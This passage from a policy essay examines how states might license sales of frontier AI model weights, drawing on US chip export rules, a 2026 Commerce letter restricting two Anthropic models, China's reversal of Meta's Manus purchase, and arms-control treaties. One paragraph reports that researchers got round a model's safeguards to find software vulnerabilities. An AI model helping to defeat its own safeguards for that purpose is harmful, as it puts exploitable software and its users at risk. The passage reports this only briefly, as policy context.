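The November rule instead tightened controls on chips. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The control also applies if the data centre later changes how it uses the chips, and it binds whoever has them, even if they took no part in the original sale. A rule for weights could use the same wording to bind Company B, and Company C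 after it.

The chip rule does much less to stop a foreign buyer from running a model it already has. Its threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A one-terabyte model, the size of the leading open models, would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. The buyer would need many more chips to serve millions of customers, but a small team that wanted M for cyberattacks could stay far below the threshold.

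### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also impose an export control on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026, it required Anthropic to get a licence for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities.

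In export law, an export means sending something out of the United States or releasing technology to a foreigner inside it. A reexport means sending an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer means a change of user or use within one foreign country. Together, the three terms would cover every later handover of M abroad, but not a sale between American companies or a foreigner's purchase of shares in an American developer whose weights stayed where they were.

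The letter applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds the department gave for the controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for that concern, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for using this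 second ground to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

The most serious legal objection concerns remote access. BIS said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. A Fable customer receives answers to questions, but never the weights. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think BIS lacks that power now. The department could reply that customers can train a rival model on the answers they receive, but the Harvard Law Review notes that under BIS's own rules, "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it.

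That objection would hardly help Company A if it sold M's weights to a foreign buyer. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to the weights probably releases technology. Some doubt remains, because the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name one. Still, the same legal basis could be enough to stop the export of the model itself, even if it is too weak to stop foreign customers from using a chatbot.

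Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Three days later, the department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, so a court now has less reason to decide the legal questions.

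*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter of 30 June relied on promises from Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. The department may impose the requirement again if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

Anthropic made these promises, and the original letter was addressed to Anthropic alone. If the company sold the weights of Mythos 5 to another American company, nothing in the published terms would clearly bind the buyer until the department sent another letter. By then, the buyer might already have sent a copy abroad.

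### China orders Meta to give up Manus

China has gone further and reversed Meta's purchase of Butterfly Effect four months after the deal closed. Butterfly Effect makes Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The company started in China in 2022 and moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025, laying off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion and said no Chinese owners would remain.

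- **29 December 2025:** Meta acquires Manus.
- **8 January 2026:** China's commerce ministry says it will examine whether the deal complies with laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)).
- **March:** Chinese officials summon two of the founders to Beijing for questioning and bar them from leaving the country (The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026)).
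- **27 April:** China's main planning agency prohibits the purchase and orders everyone involved to withdraw from it.

China's order blocking Meta's purchase of Manus was one line long and gave no reasons, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

The agency acted under 2021 rules on the security review of foreign investment. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's analysis, the rules cover both direct and indirect investments in China, and officials can make the parties sell shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Investors in sensitive industries must file before they take control. A full review takes up to 105 working days, and longer in special circumstances.

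The agency has not explained why Chinese rules applied to Manus, a company in Singapore. Zhou, a lawyer, infers that Chinese regulators look at substance over form. Manus had developed much of its technology in China, with Chinese engineers and data, and Zhou thinks the regulators probably saw its move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid their rules.

China's concern was reasonable, because if a company could escape every control by changing its registered address, licensing would bind only companies that chose to stay. But a test based on where founders and engineers come from has no clear limit, and a company can't know in advance whether it has moved far enough away. An AI licence could deal with relocation more fairly by stating from the start that M stays under the licensing state's rules wherever Company A moves. Company A would need consent before it sent the weights abroad, and its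 investors would know that.

Meta and Manus have been separating in stages since April. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that from the start of June, Meta blocked Manus's staff from its internal data and told its own employees to move their Manus projects onto Meta's systems. That month, Stan wrote that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback, but The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) put the planned price at $2 billion, with the Chinese technology company Tencent among the investors.

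In August, Manus told some users that it would delete their data dating from 29 December onwards, the day Meta acquired the company (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By early September, Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

### What undoing a sale can achieve

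Meta owned Manus for about five months before it cut the connection between their data systems. That is plenty of time for engineers to copy code and learn how the product works. Meta can return the shares, close accounts and delete data, but it can't undo what its engineers learned. It is also unclear from the reported steps whether Meta still has any copies of the code.

Retained copies are a worse problem with weights because the file works without the people who made it. If M loses half its value every year, a copy that Company B keeps is still worth about three quarters of the purchase price after five months.

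An order to undo the sale can still help. It stops Company B from getting later versions of M, which matters more each year as the old copy becomes outdated. It can return the staff and customers to Company A. Company B could no longer openly sell M in member states, and other buyers would think harder before closing a deal without consent.

All of this depends on having leverage over the buyer. China had leverage because two of the founders were in the country and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A licensing body should not copy the travel bans, which put pressure on individuals who had not been convicted of anything. It may also have no leverage over a state-owned company that does no business in member states.

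The regulator should therefore forbid the companies to close the deal or share the weights before it has decided. If they close anyway, it should order them to stop all copying and preserve the access logs before it argues about ownership. The logs may show who opened the file, though they won't prove that no copy was leaked.

### Treaty rules on outsiders

Several treaties already restrict what members may supply to states that have not joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses:

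- **Schedule 1**, which includes nerve agents such as sarin: members may supply these only to other members, in small amounts and for purposes such as medical research. Both states must normally give 30 days' notice, and the recipient can't pass the chemical to a third state.
- **Schedule 2**, which includes ingredients for such weapons that have some industrial uses: members have generally been unable to trade these with non-members since 2000.
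- **Schedule 3**, which covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities: members may sell these to a non-member whose government certifies the end user, the purpose and the amount, and promises not to transfer them again.

An AI agreement could grade models in the same way and make the most dangerous ones available only in member states. The certificates would be less useful for weights than for chemicals. An inspector can compare the chemicals a factory bought with what it made, because production uses them up. Weights remain after use, and a non-member's government could honestly sign a certificate without knowing that someone had made a copy.

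The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to persuade states to join. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and later stop selling to them. But the protocol let members treat a non-member as a member if it could show that it was following the rules. In 1990, members also agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the phase-out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state has now joined.

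It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade ban, because the fund also helped and companies had found substitutes for the chemicals. A ban works only if outsiders need what the members sell. A state that can train its own frontier models would lose little by staying out, and might gain customers that the members turn away.

Nuclear suppliers face a problem closer to the resale of weights. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants American reactors or fuel must generally promise not to pass them on without American consent. The promise also covers new nuclear material the country produces with them. For M, the equivalent would be a promise from Company B's government that also covered fine-tuned versions and models trained on M's outputs. Each later sale would then need the original licensing state's consent, even if both seller and buyer were abroad.

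A supplier can require its consent for onward transfers, but it can't guarantee that the recipient will comply. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but could not get the plutonium back. Suppliers then agreed on common export rules, which made it harder for a buyer refused by one country to turn to another. Members of an AI agreement would need similar rules, or a foreign buyer would look for the most lenient seller.

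### When a member state leaves

States can usually leave a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. In 2003, North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, claiming that a notice it had given and then suspended in 1993 already covered the three months. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

American nuclear agreements require the recipient to accept that safeguards on what it received continue even if the agreement ends. They also let the United States demand the material back if the recipient tests a nuclear device or breaks off international inspections. An AI agreement could similarly say that a state's duties towards weights it hosts continue after it withdraws, and that foreign companies' models must be removed from its territory before the withdrawal takes effect.

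That would work reasonably well for Company A's copy in a rented data centre, which Company A could delete from abroad on the day the notice arrived. It would work badly for a developer whose home state is leaving, because its government could order it to keep everything. Members could encrypt stored copies and keep the keys in another state, but the chips running M need usable weights. The safest precaution is to limit how many states hold the most dangerous models, though many governments would resent that.

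### Objections from non-member states

Non-member states can object that the agreement would exclude them from the most important technology of the period under rules they had no part in writing. Remote access partly answers this objection. Company A can run M and send the answers to a hospital in a non-member state, so the hospital doesn't need the weights. But Anthropic's foreign customers relied on this kind of access in June and lost it within hours. HSF Kramer warns that businesses outside the United States now have to ask whether they can depend on American models at all. Remote access would be a fair substitute only if members promised a notice period before any cutoff and a chance to appeal, except in a real emergency.

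Non-members can also complain that some of them are treated better than others. The January 2025 rule left the United Arab Emirates off its list of close allies. Eighteen months later, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) gave the Emirati government and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence, in line with an agreement between the two countries. The Emirates may have offered good security in return, but a country without its money or influence could reasonably wonder what it would have to offer. The Montreal Protocol handled this better by publishing its standard and giving any outsider that met it the same treatment as members. Under a similar rule, a non-member's company could buy M if it kept the weights in a member state's approved data centre and accepted inspections there.

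The hardest complaint to answer is that members will use security as an excuse to refuse buyers. Washington published no criteria for its letter to Anthropic, and Beijing did not explain its order on Manus. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press thought that China's ban mirrored American export controls and investment curbs. An international body could reduce the suspicion by publishing its reasons and letting a refused buyer appeal to judges from states with no stake in the sale. Some suspicion would always remain, because some evidence about a buyer would come from intelligence agencies and stay secret.

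### Objections from investors

Investors worry that limits on buyers from non-member states will lower the sale price. Suppose, using invented figures, that buyers in member states would pay $800 million for M, and there is a one in four chance that a buyer elsewhere would pay $1 billion. The expected price is $850 million without a ban on buyers from non-member states and $800 million with one, a fall of about 6 per cent. The loss would be larger for a company whose likely buyers are mostly in non-member states.

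Uncertainty probably costs investors more than a known ban. After Meta's purchase of Manus closed, the sellers faced questions about whether they would have to return the money. Zhou advises founders and investors to assess the security risk before signing, and to stop assuming they can sell sensitive technology to a foreign buyer. A regulator could make that assessment much easier by publishing the list of eligible countries, ruling on a proposed buyer before the parties sign, and giving up the power to reverse a sale it has approved unless the companies misled it.

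Developers also need foreign money to pay for computing, and a broad ownership ban could leave them short of funds. The new nuclear rule keeps the security review, and the NRC expects it to bring more foreign investment into American reactors. An AI regulator could similarly welcome foreign shareholders who have no say over M's safeguards and no right to its weights. An investor who insists on a copy wants more than a financial return, and the regulator should treat that demand as a request to transfer the model.
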